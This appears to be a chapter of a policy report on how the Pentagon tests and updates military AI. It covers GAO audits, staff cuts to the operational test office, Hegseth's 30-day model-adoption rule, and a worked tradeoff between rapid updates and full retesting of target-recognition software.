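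| Retirement | Units or programs that still rely on the old version | Inventory of users and connections | Withdrawal record and preserved test data |

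## Audits of testing practice and the dispute over rapid updates

Monitoring and regression tests work only if programmes plan for them and have people to run them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has found that the Pentagon is short of both plans and people. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the armed forces to adopt new AI models within weeks of their release.

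### Ten AI projects

GAO published its newest report on the subject on 14 October 2026. According to the US broadcaster NPR, the auditors surveyed ten officials who were helping to build ten AI weapons and tools, including software that identifies targets automatically. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, and some projects were still at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

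Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in the field. This could be a good sign, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked for any.

The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300 under development. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all the projects. The survey also asked about procedure, and a team could follow every tenet and still field a classifier that relies on terrain if nobody ran a background control.

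The Pentagon division that helps projects apply the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that officials from four parts of the department said closer collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and give the council a charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

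### Cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the last independent tests before a major weapon reaches units. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's office. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), auditors reviewed staffing records and interviewed officials between January and June 2026. They counted these authorised civilian posts:

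| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* puts the total before the cuts at 126 posts. The other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the Pentagon abolished. One handled test policy and emerging technologies, so its loss could matter more for AI than the totals suggest. The cyber and space units have since recovered most. The land warfare unit, which probably covers many weapons that attack vehicles, has about a quarter of its former posts.

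The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Still, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. Officers told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know well, and pointed to a particular gap in electronic warfare.

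The Pentagon also ended its contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages its test data. In a letter published in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of both Armed Services Committees cite GAO's finding that this left officers without access to the central data for about two months. Without access to old results, testers have nothing to compare a new version with.

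Hegseth's order projected savings of $300 million a year. He later defended his wider changes to weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." GAO concluded that the cuts to the office make it more likely that weapons will reach units with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a weapon that had, though having fewer testers would make one harder to find.

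Congress gave the office 60 days to report on how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. The Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. By the end of July, the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The reports had been one of the few regular sources of independent test results on American weapons available to outsiders, and members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore them.

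### Programmes that the test office may never see

GAO also found that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Officers warned that the services could use this route to avoid the operational tests that federal law requires.

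AI may be especially likely to enter service by such routes. The National Academies interviewed Air Force test leaders for a 2023 study and found that the service had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except perhaps in secret. AI had instead arrived through research projects, demonstrations, prototypes and upgrades to existing systems. One prototype matched aerial images to reference images to produce coordinates accurate enough for targeting. The study is now dated and covered only one service, but the pattern it describes would put many algorithms outside the test office's view.

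Auditors have also criticised testing for being too slow to adapt. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that programmes involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and seek continuing advice from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The members of Congress wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the recommendations. In April 2026 GAO reported separately that government agencies often buy AI as a continuing service from a vendor, and that they find it difficult to test early and evaluate continuously. If a vendor changes a model after an agency has tested it, the result may no longer apply.

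### What the 30-day rule covers

Hegseth set out the current policy in a January 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Under the memo, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must arrange with vendors for the latest models to be available for deployment "within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). The ability to do this is to be a main criterion in choosing which models to buy.

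The rule appears in a passage about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models that companies sell. On its wording, it does not apply to a classifier that a contractor trains on secret radar images, because such a classifier has no public release from which to count the 30 days. The rule requires a supply arrangement that would let units adopt every new model within 30 days of its release, but it does not order them to do so.

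A general-purpose model can still affect which targets a force attacks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If the Pentagon replaced such a model, the object detectors in Maven would keep the same weights, but staff might see different targets at the top of the list. The rule could also apply to a target recogniser built on a publicly released model, if its developer wants to keep up with each new version.

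Other parts of the strategy have no such limit. Hegseth set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements", but not tests that federal law requires. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so the board could perhaps waive its testing rules, although the strategy does not mention the directive.

Hegseth calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, testing, certification and other activities, but it is somewhat unclear what he wants to remove. Taken literally, this could mean whatever slows testers down, such as a shortage of test sites. But the same sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts some test requirements as blockers. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he has also said that the department now treats such barriers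 as operational risks.

The strategy requires officials to measure how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and the effect on missions. Neither can replace a measure of accuracy, because staff may use a target recogniser heavily without knowing how often it is wrong.

The office responsible for the 30-day arrangement also writes the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI, and in the spring of 2026 it assumed oversight of Maven, AFCEA reports. Combining these roles could make testing faster, but it also gives the people under pressure to deploy a model influence over how strictly others test it.

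### What the June memorandum adds

In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, President Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires deployment within a month, but the text the White House published contains no such deadline. Trump also ordered a classified annex.

The memorandum also requires "rigorous" testing. The Secretary of War and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, including ways to keep systems reliable after deployment. White House officials review the methods before publication, and some may stay classified. Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, provided that Congress pays for it. Kane and Chaudhry object that he neither named an office responsible for assurance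 nor directed any funding to it. Trump assigned the writing of the methods, but they will be of little use if nobody is there to apply them to each new model.

The Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September goes further on monitoring. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction directs each part of the department to verify that an AI capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment, and to check those benchmarks continuously during use. If officials apply this to target recognisers, the three who could not tell GAO whether anyone would monitor their projects will need to settle that question. The instruction leaves each part of the department to decide which risks and remedies apply to each use.

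### The case for quick updates

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that a force should be "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". He wants feedback from operators within days. Delay can also lead to civilian deaths, because a frozen model keeps making its known mistakes while testers examine the replacement.

Supporters of quick updates can also argue that small, frequent changes are safer than large, rare ones. When a developer changes one thing at a time, testers can trace a new fault to its cause and restore the previous version. A computer can repeat a test on thousands of stored images overnight. Some updates also add safeguards, such as the checks for outdated intelligence that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike. Few people would want those to wait for a year-long test programme.

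### The case for full retesting

The main objection to rapid updates is that an update can look small to a developer but change the model a lot. Changing one library entry or threshold may be a small step, but retraining often is not. When Yan and colleagues retrained the same network on the same kind of photographs, 6.4% of its answers went from right to wrong.

Frequent releases also give faults more chances to get through. Suppose that 10% of updates contain a serious fault and that automated tests catch 80% of them. A serious fault would then reach units about once every 12 years with four updates a year, and about once a year with weekly updates. For the annual risk to be the same, each weekly update would have to be 13 times less likely to contain a serious fault.

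People still have to design the tests, label new images and investigate failures, and the Pentagon is short of people to do this. If a quarter of the 173 programmes on the operational test office's list each updated an algorithm every month, there would be about 520 releases a year. The office has 45 civilian posts and does not review every software release, so most of the work would fall to the services and the developers. Evaluators of general-purpose models are also under growing pressure. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released four models a year, a new one would arrive about every 11 days.

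Kane and Chaudhry support much of the effort to remove barriers, and speed is part of their case for more testing. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then work around it, so rushing evaluation to speed up adoption could slow it down. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not said how those projects are going.

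### What the choice depends on

Much of the disagreement is about how much accuracy a force loses by waiting and how many faults a quick test would find. Suppose an enemy covers its tanks with new netting, and the current model finds 60% of them while a retrained version would find 85%. If 20 tanks a day come into the system's view, the force misses about five more tanks for each day it waits. Suppose also that 10% of updates have a hidden fault that makes the software label three more buses a day as tanks, and that the force would take 20 days to notice this in the field.

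The table compares three ways of releasing the update. The second column shows results for the update just described, and the third for one that raises the share of tanks found from 84% to just 85%. The last column gives an average over many updates.

| Release policy | Extra tanks missed, large improvement | Extra tanks missed, small improvement | Extra buses labelled as tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
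| At once, with no test | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After a one-day automated test that catches 80% of faults | 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| After a 20-day test that catches every fault | 100 | 4 | 0 |

The one-day test is worth running for both updates. For each, it prevents almost five mislabelled buses and leads to at most five missed tanks. Whether to continue to the full 20-day test depends on the size of the improvement. For each further mislabelled bus it prevents, the full test means missing about 79 more tanks if the improvement is large and about three if it is small. A commander might reasonably release the update with the large improvement after a day and hold the other for the full 20 days.

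The figures are invented, and a different catch rate would change the result. If the one-day test found only 20% of faults, it would leave 4.8 mislabelled buses per update, and the full test would result in about 20 missed tanks for each mislabelled bus it prevented, even for the large improvement. The calculation also assumes that the force knows how well the new model finds tanks under the netting, which requires some labelled images of them.

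### How fast accuracy falls without updates

Shaya's scene changes and the Air Force's missile-recognition test show how far accuracy can fall when conditions change. Neither measures how often such changes happen in war, so neither gives a rate of decay. The rate may also be uneven. A model might perform well for eight months and then fail within a week because the enemy has introduced new camouflage. A fixed update schedule suits that pattern badly, since most updates would bring little benefit and the one that mattered might come weeks late. If the change happened at a random point in a monthly cycle, the force would wait an average of 15 days for the next release, plus testing time.

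The choice of base algorithm also affects how often updates are needed. Training with swapped backgrounds removed almost all of A-ConvNet's performance loss in new clutter, so a force using that version would have had no urgent need for an update when the vehicles moved to new ground. Some of the demand for rapid updates comes from algorithms' reliance on spurious patterns, and better initial training data could remove that part of the demand.

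A force could measure how quickly an algorithm loses accuracy by keeping one version frozen and scoring it every month on newly labelled images from the field. If accuracy drops by one point a month, the version in use loses less than a point during a 20-day test of its replacement. If accuracy drops by 20 points in a week, the force has a reason to shorten the test and knows which images the new version must get right.

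### How much automated tests catch

A regression test finds every negative flip on its stored images, provided that the labels are right. This is an advantage over average accuracy, and the test needs little staff time once the images exist. Whether it detects other errors depends on what those images cover. If an update makes the software worse only at recognising lorries from steep angles, and the stored set has no such images, the update will still pass.

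This gap matters most for the updates that a force is likely to rush, such as retraining on pictures of newly camouflaged tanks. If the developer adds no similar pictures of civilian vehicles, the update may cause the kind of loss Shaya measured with a partly filled library. The update could easily pass a hurried programme's existing test, which would contain no images from the new conditions. Adding even a few dozen images of civilian vehicles under those conditions could reveal a large failure.

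A force could estimate the share of faults its current automated test catches by running the test on past updates whose faults were discovered later, in operational trials or in use. If the test caught 16 of 20 such faults, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence range from about 56% to 94%. This estimate would probably be too high, because the 20 cannot include faults that nobody has discovered.
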